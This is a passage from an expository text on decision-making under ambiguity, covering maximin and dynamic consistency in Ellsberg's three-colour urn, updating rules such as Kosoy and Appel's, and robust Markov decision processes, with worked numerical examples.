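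The similarity between the standard and malevolent groups is weaker evidence than it looks. With fewer than 75 people in the two groups combined, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. And 45.5% of bettors with malevolent fillers bet on a single unknown colour, which isn't part of any equilibrium without randomisation. Dominiak and Duersch think some of these subjects probably ignored the filler. More than a fifth of the benevolent group still chose the known odds twice, although their partner wanted them to win.

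Some people probably avoid unknown odds because they suspect an opponent, but this doesn't mean that maximin requires the suspicion. The experiment does weaken one argument for the rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms are appealing partly because preferring known odds seems reasonable. If it seems reasonable mainly because we imagine an experimenter who doesn't want to pay, we can learn little from that intuition about how to treat the weather or a coin of unknown bias.

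*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024), however, found that clarifying the decision problem moved subjects towards the choices that models of ambiguity aversion predict, whether or not those choices also fitted expected utility. The paper presents this as support for the view that people find such behaviour appealing as a norm. The result makes it less likely that the preference is just a misunderstanding of the task, although people can understand a problem and still endorse a bad rule. Someone who relies on the intuition could ask whether she would still prefer the known odds if a friend had filled the urn.

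## Can a worst-case agent keep to its plan?

An agent who dislikes unknown odds may want to change her bet after learning something, even if she knew beforehand that she might learn it. This can happen whether or not she believes she faces an opponent. A maximin policy guarantees its value only if she carries out all of it, so she needs to know whether she will still want to follow the later steps when she reaches them.

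### Hearing that the ball is not yellow

Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows the problem. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and looks at it. If it is yellow, the agent wins at once. Otherwise, she is told that it isn't yellow and bets on red or black. A win is worth 1.

Let $y$ be the share of yellow balls, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The share of black balls is then $2/3-y$. If she plans to bet on black, her chance of winning is $y+(2/3-y)=2/3$, whatever $y$ is. If she plans to bet on red, it is $1/3+y$, which could be as low as 1/3, so she plans to bet on black.

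Now she hears "not yellow" and updates each distribution in her credal set by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1-y}.$$

This is 1/3 if the urn has no yellow balls and 1 if it has no black ones. The chance of black therefore runs from 0 to 2/3.

| | Guarantee before the draw | Guarantee after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | **2/3** | 0 |
| Bet on red | 1/3 | **1/3** |

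She drops her plan and bets on red. Before the draw, a shortage of black balls didn't worry her, because it meant more yellow ones. After the announcement, the yellow balls can no longer help her, but she still has to allow for an urn with no black balls.

If she foresees this, she values betting later at only 1/3, since she knows she will choose red. Committing to black beforehand is worth 2/3 to her, so she would give up as much as 1/3 to choose before she hears anything.

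If she doesn't foresee it, she can pay to change her plan and then pay again to change it back. For example, if she starts out committed to red, she pays 0.1 to commit to black instead, which raises her guarantee from 1/3 to 2/3. On hearing "not yellow", she pays another 0.1 to switch back, which leaves her with her original bet and 0.2 poorer. If the ball is yellow, she wins the prize she would have won anyway, but has paid 0.1.

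Tossing a coin reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. After "not yellow", tossing a coin to choose the colour guarantees 1/2, more than either bet does. Before the draw, a plan to toss the coin also guarantees only 1/2, so she would still pay up to 1/6 to commit to black.

### Two bookies

Grünwald and Halpern explain such reversals by asking when their bookie has to choose a distribution. In one game the bookie chooses before the observation, and in the other after both players have seen it.

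The first bookie has to fill the urn before the draw. Leaving out black balls means putting in yellow ones, which pay the agent, so the bookie can't push her expected payoff below 2/3 if she plans to bet on black. The second bookie decides how likely black is only after seeing that the ball isn't yellow, and so can make black impossible without adding yellow balls. The agent should therefore bet on black against the first bookie but on red against the second, or use the coin if she has one.

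Her advance plan is an equilibrium strategy in the first game, and her later choice, based on her updated set, is an equilibrium strategy in the second. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency as long as she is clear about which game she is playing, because in each game the same strategy is right before and after the observation. They cite independent work by Ozdenoren and Peck (2008) as similar in spirit. *Ambiguity aversion, games against nature, and dynamic consistency* also shows that choices that seem to conflict can belong to different games against Nature.

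The mistake, then, is to plan against one bookie and act against the other. In the urn example, the plan for the first game seems the better one to keep. That game fits the facts better, because somebody filled the urn before the draw and the announcement didn't remove any black balls.

Another of their examples further strengthens the case for keeping the plan. Suppose a machine has two possible settings, and the agent doesn't know which one is in use. The machine shows a coloured light and then lands on heads or tails.

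| | Chance of green light | Chance of heads after green | Chance of heads after red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Setting B | 1% | 1% | 99% |

If she bets on heads whichever light she sees, she wins about 98% of the time under either setting. But if she sees green and updates separately under each setting, the chance of heads is 99% under A and 1% under B, so a bet on heads guarantees only a 1% chance of winning. The guarantee also falls to 1% if she sees red. She would therefore abandon a plan that was almost certain to win, although she knew beforehand that she would do so whichever light she saw.

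Updating each setting separately ignores how likely each one made the light. Green is 99 times as likely under A as under B, so it is strong evidence for A if somebody fixed the setting before the light came on. Her caution makes sense if the setting can change afterwards, because green is then no evidence for A.

### Making the set rectangular

One remedy is to give the first bookie the same freedom as the second. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider stated the general condition in 2003. A credal set is rectangular if it lets Nature choose the chances at each step without regard to its choices at other steps. With a single observation, this means that we can combine the chances of the observation from one member of the set with the chances of what follows each observation from any other members, and the resulting distribution will always be in the set.

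The agent can then work backwards from the last step and get the same worst expected utility as if she had judged the plan as a whole. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, with a rectangular set, any rule that is optimal after the observation is also optimal before it.

The reverse holds if every distribution in the set gives every observation some chance of occurring. Without that condition, a plan that includes a poor choice can tie for best. If the worst distribution rules out an observation, the agent's planned response to it doesn't affect the plan's worst case, so she may have to correct the plan if the observation occurs.

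The agent's set of probabilities for the urn isn't rectangular. The chance of "not yellow" can be anything from 1/3 to 1, and so can the chance of red given "not yellow", but their product is the chance of red, which is always 1/3 because a third of the balls are red. A rectangular set would have to allow every pair of these values, so the chance of red could be anything from 1/9 to 1.

| | Guarantee with the original set | Guarantee with the rectangular set |
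|---|---|---|
| Bet on red alone | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Plan to bet on red (wins on red or yellow) | 1/3 | **1/3** |
| Plan to bet on black (wins on black or yellow) | **2/3** | 0 |

With the larger set, she plans to bet on red and does so when she hears "not yellow". She is consistent, but she no longer uses her knowledge that a bet on red wins a third of the time. Offered a sure 0.2 or a simple bet on red, she takes the 0.2. Epstein and Schneider acknowledged the difficulty, writing of this urn that "in some settings, ambiguity may render dynamic consistency problematic."

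How much she loses depends on what she expects to hear. If the announcement were "red" or "not red", she would lose nothing, because her original set would already be rectangular. The chance of red is fixed at 1/3, and the chance of black given "not red" can be anything from 0 to 1. Rectangularity also suits a two-stage process in which one urn decides whether the ball is yellow and a separate urn decides between red and black. The two unknown chances are then unrelated, and the overall chance of red is not known to be 1/3. So the condition is reasonable for some problems and badly wrong for others, and in a long process the extra distributions can accumulate.

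### Remembering what yellow would have paid

Kosoy and Appel wanted infra-Bayesian agents to be dynamically consistent without enlarging the set, so they changed the way the agents update. After an observation $E$, the agent keeps two things for each distribution $P$ in her set. One is the chance of each outcome that is still possible, without rescaling these chances to sum to 1. The other is the expected utility that her plan would have brought if $E$ had not occurred. She then scores an act $a$ by

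$$\min_{P\in C}\Big\{P(E)\,\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)\mid E]+P(\text{not }E)\,\mathbb{E}_P[U\mid\text{not }E]\Big\},$$

where $U$ is the utility of what she had planned for the other branch.

In the urn, the other branch is the one where the ball is yellow and she wins. It contributes $y$ to both scores:

| Share of yellow balls | Chance of red | Chance of black | Carried from the yellow branch | Score for red | Score for black |
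|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The lowest score for red is 1/3 and the lowest for black is 2/3, so she bets on black as planned. She made the plan from these same figures, so her ranking can't change. In the example with the coloured lights, the same calculation keeps her betting on heads.

She needs both parts of the record. If she kept the unscaled chances but forgot the yellow branch, red would score 1/3 for every composition and black could score 0, so she would switch to red.

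The drawback is that her choice now depends on something that didn't happen. If a yellow ball had meant losing instead of winning, the carried value would be zero, and she would bet on red after hearing "not yellow". The same urn, announcement and bets thus lead to different choices, depending on a prize she can no longer receive. This violates the principle decision theorists call consequentialism, which requires an agent to ignore branches of the decision tree that she can no longer reach.

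One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work saw no reason to think that an earlier self who can only offer advice was right and the present self wrong. Kosoy replied that a Bayesian could ask the same question about her prior, and that it is still interesting to ask what happens if the earlier self can enforce her opinions. She also gave a practical reason for consistency. Her theory measures learning regret from the starting point, so an algorithm designed to keep that regret low should stay consistent with that point. She allowed exceptions, such as an agent who has good reason to trust her later reasoning more than her present reasoning.

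That seems a good reason for a designer who wants her learning agent to carry out the policy she evaluated. It is less persuasive for an agent who has already heard "not yellow" and is deciding for herself.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed another kind of consistent updating in 2007. They keep Bayes' rule but apply it only to part of the credal set, which they choose so that the plan remains optimal. For example, the agent could discard every composition with more yellow balls than red ones. After "not yellow", black would then guarantee 1/2 and red 1/3. But she has no evidence against the compositions she discards, and she would keep them all if yellow paid nothing. Her choice therefore still depends on the closed branch, although the dependence is now in her beliefs instead of in a separate term.

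Such updating rules are less arbitrary than they may look. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2019) study games between ambiguity-averse players and require each player's strategy to be optimal at every point where she might have to act. They make no explicit assumption about updating, but show that this requirement is equivalent to optimality under beliefs that players update by a particular generalisation of Bayes' rule.

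### Keeping to the plan anyway

An agent can also update each distribution by Bayes' rule, see that red now has the better guarantee, and still bet on black because that was her plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. She secures the 2/3 without paying anyone to bind her. In the urn example, she bets the same way as an agent who still counts the value of the yellow branch, but unlike that agent, whose ranking never changed, she acts against her current ranking.

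Resolve is rational if she wanted a policy that wins at least two thirds of the time whatever the urn contains, because betting on black completes that policy. If she instead wants the best guarantee for the bet in front of her, she has no reason to choose black. The earlier defence of Rawls, that worst-case reasoning is better suited to whole plans than to single choices, favours judging the policy as a whole.

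The same issue arises in any plan that uses a coin. In the earlier urn example, where the chance of either colour was between 0.3 and 0.7, an agent plans to toss a coin to choose a colour instead of taking the sure 0.4, because the toss guarantees 0.5. Suppose the toss selects red. A bet on red guarantees only 0.3, so she now prefers the sure 0.4 and takes it if she can still withdraw. Randomising, which mattered so much in the games against Nature, therefore helps only an agent who will act on the result of the toss.

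### Planning around a later self

An agent who can't rely on her own resolve can use what economists call consistent planning. She works backwards from the last step, predicts what she will do there, and chooses the best first step given that prediction. In the three-colour urn, she predicts that she will bet on red, so she pays to commit herself to black.

This avoids paying twice to end up where she started, but it can make her avoid free information. Grünwald and Halpern take a simple case from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the chance that the second lands heads is 1/2. After she sees the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

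Suppose she can bet on heads for the second toss or take a sure 0.4. If she doesn't look at the first toss, she bets, because the bet is worth 0.5 to her. If she looks, she will take the 0.4 whatever she sees. She would therefore pay up to 0.1 not to look.

An agent with a single prior never has to avoid information, because she can always ignore what she learns and still expect to do as well as before. Grünwald and Halpern attribute the difference to the second bookie, who also sees the observation and may benefit from it more than the agent does. But this is an odd reason to avoid the observation if nobody is choosing the second toss in response to the first. People sensibly pay to restrict their future choices when they expect to be drunk or tempted, but here the agent's later self has the same tastes and knows more.

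### Two bets in a row

Adam Elga used a pair of bets in 2010 to argue that a rational agent needs a single probability for each hypothesis. The first bet loses \$10 if some hypothesis is true and wins \$15 if it is false. The second, offered immediately afterwards, wins \$15 if the hypothesis is true and loses \$10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains \$5 for certain. Elga thought that no rational agent who knew both bets were coming would turn both down.

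Suppose the agent puts the chance that the hypothesis is true between 0.1 and 0.8. The first bet alone has a worst-case expected value of −\$5, and the second −\$7.50. If she judges each bet by itself, she declines both and gives up the sure gain from taking them together.

A maxmin agent can solve the problem by looking ahead. Once she has taken the first bet, adding the second raises her guarantee from −\$5 to \$5, so she will take it. She can predict this, so she takes the first bet. She doesn't need resolve to follow the plan, because she learns nothing between the two bets and the plan still looks best at the second step.

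Keeping to a plan is harder under Levi's E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best under some distribution in the set. If the chance is 0.8, the best plan is to decline the first bet and take the second, for an expected gain of \$10. The agent may therefore decline the first bet. But when the second is offered, she may decline it too, because declining is best if the chance is 0.1. She can therefore gain nothing even though both of her choices were permissible.

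Jake Chandler argued in 2014 that Elga hadn't justified so strong a principle, and that at least one rule for credal sets, though not every one, satisfies a slightly weaker principle. Elga's bets are therefore good evidence against judging bets one at a time, but they don't show that the agent needs a single probability. The three-colour urn is more difficult for maximin, because the agent's earlier and later preferences can conflict there even when she looks ahead.

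### Hill's redescription of the tree

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the usual formulation of dynamic consistency is mistaken. A contingent plan covers the situations the agent thinks she might be in. If she thinks she might hear something other than "yellow" or "not yellow", we can't test her consistency on those two announcements alone.

Hill's example, about an investor in a drug company, has the same structure as the urn. Suppose the agent thinks she may hear nothing before she has to bet. If she hears nothing, she prefers black, because it also wins if the ball is yellow. If she hears "not yellow", she prefers red. Her preference beforehand, whether for red or black, therefore matches what she would want in at least one of these situations, and a preference for black no longer conflicts with her later choices taken together.

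With Hill's numbers, the chance of hearing nothing is 2/3 and the chance of hearing "yellow" is between 1/12 and 1/6. If she commits to black, she is guaranteed about 0.53, and if she commits to red, about 0.39. Waiting is worth about 0.61, since she can bet on black if she hears nothing and on red if she hears "not yellow", so she has no reason to pay to choose early.

But in the original example she knew exactly which announcements were possible. Hill proves that in this case a dynamically consistent agent's credal set must be rectangular for those announcements, so she would not have preferred black in the first place. Someone who does prefer black must therefore be inconsistent or have a different tree in mind. This gives economists a good reason to check the tree when they build a model, and it justifies rectangular sets better than convenience does. It is less helpful to an agent who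 knows both the announcements and the number of red balls, because she has to enlarge her set beyond what her knowledge supports or give up consistency.

Hill applies the same idea to information. In the argument that a maxmin agent refuses free information, she uses one credal set to evaluate both hearing it and not hearing it. Hill argues that deciding to hear it can itself change her set, because the decision changes what she expects to believe later. He proves that a consistent agent will accept information in every decision problem if and only if the set she has after accepting lies inside the set she has after declining.

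Suppose she expects to learn whether the ball is red, and someone offers to tell her whether it is yellow. She has to choose between a simple bet on red and one on black.

| | What she expects to learn | Chance of yellow | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She declines and bets at once | Nothing before the bet | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The offer adds to what she expected | The exact colour | 2/9 to 4/9 | 5/9 |
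| The offer replaces what she expected | Only whether it is yellow | 1/5 to 3/5 | 2/15 |

The agent accepts new information if it adds to what she was already expecting to learn, but may refuse it if it replaces some of that. Hill therefore says that she turns down information only when it has an opportunity cost, which is the loss of the information it replaces.

The table gives some reason to doubt this explanation. She can guarantee 1/3 by betting on red at once, without using any information about red. Her guarantee falls to 2/15 because her new set allows the chance of red to be as low as 2/15. Hill compares this with insurance, where the chance of damage can depend on the policy a person buys. But a person with full insurance may take less care of her house, whereas agreeing to hear an announcement doesn't change the number of red balls in the urn.

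### Sunk costs or closed ears

In 2009 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used problems like these against the whole literature on ambiguity aversion. If we accept Ellsberg's choices as rational, they argued, we have to accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as caring about sunk costs or avoiding information. They also denied that a credal set represents beliefs in the ordinary sense, since nobody had a useful account of how to update it. They thought people make Ellsberg's choices in experiments by misapplying habits that serve them well where somebody can manipulate the odds. Dominiak and Duersch's subjects often bet as if the experimenter were an opponent, which gives this explanation some support.

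The remedies so far seem to force the first choice on the agent. If she keeps counting the value of the yellow branch, a prize she can't win affects her bet. If she doesn't, and has no other way to bind herself, she would pay not to be told whether she is on that branch.

Marciano Siniscalchi replied that these consequences reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. An agent who values a hedge will want to protect it, and information can undo it. Paying to commit herself is then reasonable, and it can look like a dislike of information only because she cannot both hear the information and commit. This account describes the urn fairly but is less convincing for Walley's two tosses, where she protects herself only from her own reaction to a coin.

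The charge about sunk costs is only partly right. If the agent paid 0.2 to enter the game, that cost would lower both scores by the same amount under every distribution, so under Kosoy and Appel's rule it couldn't affect her bet. The yellow prize does affect her bet because its expected value depends on the composition of the urn, and the compositions that are worst for black are the ones that made yellow most likely. She is therefore not trying to recover a loss, but she is still counting the yellow prize as a hedge when she can no longer win it.

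Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about beliefs is stronger. Kosoy and Appel do provide a way to update, but the updated object includes the utility of a branch that can no longer occur, so an agent with a different utility function would need a different number for that branch. The agent can use this object to choose her actions, but it is hard to read as a description of what she believes about the ball.

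### Consistent agents and Bayesians

Full consistency also matters for whether maximin is a distinct theory of choice, because Bade (2016) shows that agents who follow through with any plan that was optimal beforehand behave indistinguishably from Bayesians.

The three-colour urn shows how this can happen. A Bayesian who thinks that two thirds of the balls are black and none are yellow plans to bet on black, and does so when she hears "not yellow". A maxmin agent who keeps to her plan does the same. An observer who sees only the bet can't tell which of them made it. This extends Kuzmics's point about single choices to sequences of choices.

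Bade proposes a weaker requirement, which she calls dynamic semi-consistency. Agents must follow through with every optimal plan that doesn't randomise, but not with every optimal plan that does. Seeing how an independent coin has landed doesn't change their preferences. The agent behaves this way if she takes the sure 0.4 after her coin lands on the side for which she had planned to bet on red. Different attitudes to ambiguity can then lead to different predictions, and the equilibria of games between such players may differ substantially.

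A maxmin agent with no consistency can end up paying for nothing, but if she is completely consistent, her rule has no observable effect on her choices. Semi-consistency can avoid both problems, but only because she can't count on the guarantee from a coin toss.

### Which principle people give up

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) used a variation of the three-colour urn experiment in which subjects chose both before and after receiving a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, and behaved like expected-utility maximisers who update by Bayes' rule. Most ambiguity-averse subjects violated at least one of the two principles, and they were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency.

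Ambiguity-averse people thus seem more inclined to change their plans than to let a branch that can no longer be reached affect their choices. This is evidence against consistent updating as a description of how people behave. It has little bearing on Kosoy's reason for using consistent updating, since a designer may want an artificial agent to carry out a policy that most people would abandon halfway.

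## How caution accumulates over many steps

A maximin agent with rectangular credal sets sticks to her plan because these sets let Nature choose the probabilities at each step freely. She may lose little from this in a single decision but a great deal over a long series. To see how much she can lose, we can assume that she already knows her credal sets and only has to plan.

### The robust Markov decision process

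In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the current state, takes an action and incurs a loss. The next state is then drawn from a known distribution that depends only on the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, each state $s$ and action $a$ has a set $C(s,a)$ of possible distributions instead of one.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973. Garud Iyengar developed much of the modern theory in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Iyengar with showing that, for rectangular sets, the worst case for a whole plan breaks into a series of one-step worst cases.

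If $\ell(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$, the lowest total loss that the agent can guarantee from each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[\ell(s,a)+\gamma\max_{P\in C(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

This is the earlier step-by-step recursion, with losses in place of rewards and states in place of histories. Totals are not rescaled here, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 every year forever adds up to 10.

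### Managing tigers

An example from infra-Bayesian work concerns a local population of Sumatran tigers. Each year a conservation group can pay to control poaching or do nothing. If it controls poaching, the population has a 6% chance of dying out that year. If it does nothing, the risk depends on how well the tigers' core subpopulations are connected, which is hard to estimate. The group thinks the risk is between 8% and 20%.

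Suppose that extinction is permanent and brings a loss of 1 in every later year, that a year of management costs 0.35, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Extinction then has a total loss of 10. The total loss $M$ from managing every year satisfies

$$M=0.35+0.9\,(0.06\times10+0.94\,M),$$

so it is about 5.78. If the group never manages and the yearly risk is $p$, its total loss is $9p/(0.1+0.9p)$.

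| | Risk 8% | Risk 14% | Risk 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage every year | 5.78 | 5.78 | **5.78** | 1.59 |
| Do nothing | **4.19** | **5.58** | 6.43 | **0.65** |

Under maximin the group manages, because its worst-case loss is then 5.78, compared with 6.43 if it does nothing. A group that minimises expected loss and puts the risk at 14% does nothing, as does a group that chooses between these two policies by minimax regret. Compared with doing nothing, managing increases the loss by about 0.20 if the risk is really 14% and reduces it by 0.65 if the risk is 20%. An expected-loss minimiser would also manage if its estimate were above about 15.2%, so it disagrees with maximin here only over a fairly narrow range of estimates.

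Given the same uncertainty about a single year's risk, the group takes a precaution in a long plan but not in a short one. Suppose it counts losses only up to some final year and works backwards from there. It manages only if six or more years remain, including the current one. With fewer years left, it does nothing even under maximin, because an extinction would bring few years of loss.

This calculation must include the loss for the current step. A recursion that carried back only the final year's loss would treat management as free, and the group would manage in every year but the last, however much it cost.

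### Why the best action doesn't change

With an unlimited horizon and a constant discount factor, the group faces the same problem every year that the tigers are still alive, so it doesn't need to keep track of the year. A stationary policy always uses the same action, or the same lottery over actions, in the same state.

To show that a stationary policy is optimal, we can first check that the robust Bellman equation has only one solution. If two guesses at $V$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, putting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most $\gamma d$, since averaging, taking a maximum and taking a minimum cannot enlarge the difference. Repeating the step therefore brings any two guesses to the same $V$.

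By construction, an agent who takes the minimising action in every state guarantees a loss of at most $V$. No plan can guarantee less, even if it uses the whole history. Suppose we pick from each $C(s,a)$ the distribution that is worst according to $V$. Because the set is rectangular, these choices together form a possible environment. It is an ordinary Markov decision process in which every plan has a loss of at least $V$. For the tigers, this is the environment with a 20% risk under inaction, where no plan does better than managing every year.

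We can model the problem as a stochastic game, a game that moves between states as the players act. The agent picks an action, Nature picks a distribution from $C(s,a)$, and chance draws the next state. In the tiger game, the group's expected loss changes linearly with the current year's risk, so Nature can always do its worst at one end of the range. It chooses 20% every year, even if we let it change the risk from year to year.

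The agent does not need to randomise when Nature can choose a distribution separately for every state and action. Some rectangular sets instead link the actions in a state, so that a distribution that makes one action worse makes another better. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that every optimal policy may then be random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the optimal policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 73%.

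### Long-run averages

Some planners care about the average loss per year over an unlimited future instead of a discounted total. By that measure, the choice of policy makes no difference for the tigers, because the population eventually dies out with probability one under either policy and the average loss is 1. Management would raise the expected time to extinction from 5 years to almost 17 in the worst case, but a finite delay doesn't change an average over an unlimited future.

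The average becomes useful if the group can recover from an extinction. Suppose reintroducing tigers is free and succeeds with a 10% chance each year. Management then has an average loss of 0.594. Doing nothing has an average loss of 0.444 at a risk of 8%, 0.583 at 14%, and 0.667 at 20%. Maximin again selects management, although doing nothing again has the lower expected loss at 14%.

The average loss can also jump when the risk changes only slightly. Without reintroduction, it is 0 if the yearly risk is exactly zero, but 1 for any fixed positive risk, however small. Grand-Clément notes that with jumps like this there may be no worst-case environment, only environments that get closer and closer to the worst value without reaching it.

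### One unknown shared by two states

In the tiger problem only one probability is unknown. Most of the excess caution in robust planning comes from unknown probabilities in different states that depend on a common cause. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two states. She succeeds with probability $q$ in one and $1-q$ in the other, where $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1. If $q$ has a single fixed value, her chance of success is

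$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12.$$

If Nature can choose the probability separately in each state, it makes success impossible in both, and the decision maker can guarantee only 0. She therefore accepts a sure 0.4 offered before the coin toss, which she turns down in the first model. Walley's two coin tosses have the same structure.

As with the two bookies, the right model depends on whether anything can change $q$ after the coin lands. The choice matters more over a long plan. Suppose a courier has to cross two valleys equally often. On average, a crossing is 95% likely to be safe, but an unknown prevailing wind raises this probability by up to 4 percentage points in one valley and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The table gives the guaranteed probability that all her crossings are safe.

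| Number of crossings | No uncertainty, 95% each | One wind for both valleys | Each valley chosen separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.593 | 0.389 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.009 |

If both valleys share a single wind, it hardly matters which wind Nature chooses, because a loss in one valley is mostly offset by a gain in the other. If Nature chooses separately for each valley, it can make the wind unfavourable in both. Compared with a shared wind, this lowers the courier's guarantee by about a third over ten crossings and to about an eighth over fifty. If she could stay at home for a sure 0.5, she would make the ten crossings under a shared wind but refuse them under separate winds.

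Estimating the sets from data can have a similar effect. Grand-Clément shows that if a credal set has a 95% chance of containing the true transition probabilities, the agent has at least a 95% chance of getting at least her guaranteed value. But suppose she builds the set from a hundred independent estimates, each with its own 95% interval. The chance that all the intervals are correct is only about 0.6%. To be 95% sure of the whole set, she needs intervals of about 99.95% confidence, which are about 1.8 times as wide if the errors are normally distributed. Nature can then choose the bad end of every interval at once, although independent errors would almost never all fall at the bad ends together.

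### What Nature can observe

The modeler also has to specify what Nature knows when it chooses. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors in each round. The agent opens a door, gets the prize one step later if it is there, and then starts again. With a discount factor of 0.9, picking the right door every time would be worth 4.74.

| When Nature places the prize | A best policy | Guaranteed value |
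|---|---|---|
| Once, behind the same door forever | Toss a coin in the first round, then go to the right door | 4.29 |
| Every round, before the agent picks a door | Toss a coin every round | 2.37 |
| Every round, after seeing her pick | Nothing helps | 0 |

If the prize never moves, she learns where it is after one round, so a policy that uses the history is much better than a stationary one. This is consistent with the result about stationary policies, which requires convex sets when Nature can't see the agent's action. The set here isn't convex, because it contains only "always left" and "always right". If we make it convex by letting the prize's position be drawn afresh each round, with any fixed probability of being on the left, her guarantee falls to 2.37, because at a probability of one half she can't learn anything useful from past rounds.

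So making the set of environments convex can lower the worst-case value in a sequential problem, although it didn't in the games against Nature considered earlier. In those games, a mixture meant drawing one environment at the start and keeping it, so the prize stayed in the same place. Mixing the probabilities within each step adds environments in which the prize keeps moving.

For the other two rows, Grand-Clément proves that letting Nature see the current state effectively makes the set rectangular. If Nature sees the state but not the action, we can replace the set with the smallest one that lets Nature choose separately in each state. If Nature also sees the action, it can choose separately for each action too. In both cases a stationary policy is optimal, because what the agent learns from past transitions may no longer hold.

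Nature can also gain from varying its choice over time when it has to choose before it sees the current state. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, someone moves between two towns and earns 1 for each day that she ends in the town where she began it. Each day Nature sends her to the first town with a probability that must be the same whichever town she is in. If that probability is fixed over time, she earns at least about 4.99 out of a possible 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. If Nature can choose a new probability each day, it can send her back and forth so that she earns nothing. She has no decisions to make, so the whole loss comes from letting Nature vary its choice.

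For a convex rectangular set, the best guarantee is the same whether the transition probabilities are fixed or change over time. This helps when the agent doesn't know which is true. For example, the tigers' yearly risk may vary with the supply of prey, and the group can plan without knowing how.

### Several agents and Nature

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends these methods to agents who act at the same time, such as drones sharing airspace. It gives each transition probability an upper and a lower limit and adds Nature as another player. When two agents have directly opposed interests, Nature sides with one against the other. In tests on large benchmark problems, solving these games took about as much effort as solving games with known probabilities.

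When the agents' interests only partly conflict, it is less obvious whom Nature should oppose. In He and Parker's model, Nature minimises the agents' total payoff. They also require an equilibrium to remain one under every possible set of transition probabilities, and show that such an equilibrium may not exist even if each possible game has one. Minimising the total makes sense for a designer responsible for the whole system. But an agent who cares only about her own payoff might fear a different Nature, since the transitions worst for her may be good for everyone else.

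### Why shared unknowns are hard to plan with

One reason to choose the worst case separately in each state, despite the added pessimism, is that the robust Bellman equation can fail when the states are linked. Grand-Clément proves that it gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set of environments is rectangular, or becomes rectangular when all mixtures of its members are added. The equation takes the worst distribution in each state separately, so for its answer to be right, a single environment has to be worst in every state at once. In the example of the coin that leads to two states, no value of $q$ is worst in both, because $q=0$ is worst in one and $q=1$ in the other.

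There may not even be a best action for each state. To adapt another of Grand-Clément's examples, suppose the agent's payoff in room A is $1-p$, and in room B she can either take 0 or accept a bet worth $2p-1$, with $p$ anywhere from 0 to 1. If she is certain to start in room B, she should take 0, because $p$ might be 0. But suppose a fair coin picks the room. If she always declines the bet, she can guarantee only 0, since $p$ might be 1. If she accepts it half the time in room B, her expected payoff is

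$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac14(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

whatever $p$ is. What she should do in room B thus depends on whether she could have been in room A. This is the conflict over closed branches from the urn with yellow balls, now in a planning problem. In general the best plan may depend on the entire history, as Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013.

Finding the worst case for even a fixed plan may be infeasible. Grand-Clément adapts a proof of this from Joel Goh and colleagues. A traveller moving among $n$ towns on one-way roads illustrates the proof. She starts at home, earns 1 whenever she is there, and has no choices to make. Nature chooses the probability that she takes each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those on the roads into it. The condition on incoming roads links Nature's choices across towns and implies that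 she returns home after at most $n$ steps on average.

Nature can't lower the traveller's total by making her returns home irregular. With a discount factor of 0.9, a visit five steps away is worth 0.590 now, while a visit that is equally likely to be three or seven steps away is worth 0.604. Her total is therefore never less than $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, or about 2.44 for five towns. Nature can reduce it to this minimum only if the roads allow a tour that visits every town once before returning home. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. A fast algorithm for finding the traveller's worst case would also solve this problem quickly.

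Without the condition on incoming roads, her worst case would be easy to calculate. But if there is a loop that never passes her home, Nature could then send her into it, and her total could fall from 2.44 to 1.

Rectangular problems are easier to solve, but they can still take a lot of computation. Applying the robust Bellman equation repeatedly cuts the error by a factor of 1,000 in at most 66 rounds when the discount factor is 0.9, but may take 688 rounds at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999. Each round also requires searching for the worst distribution in every state, and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* warns that this search can be too slow in practice.

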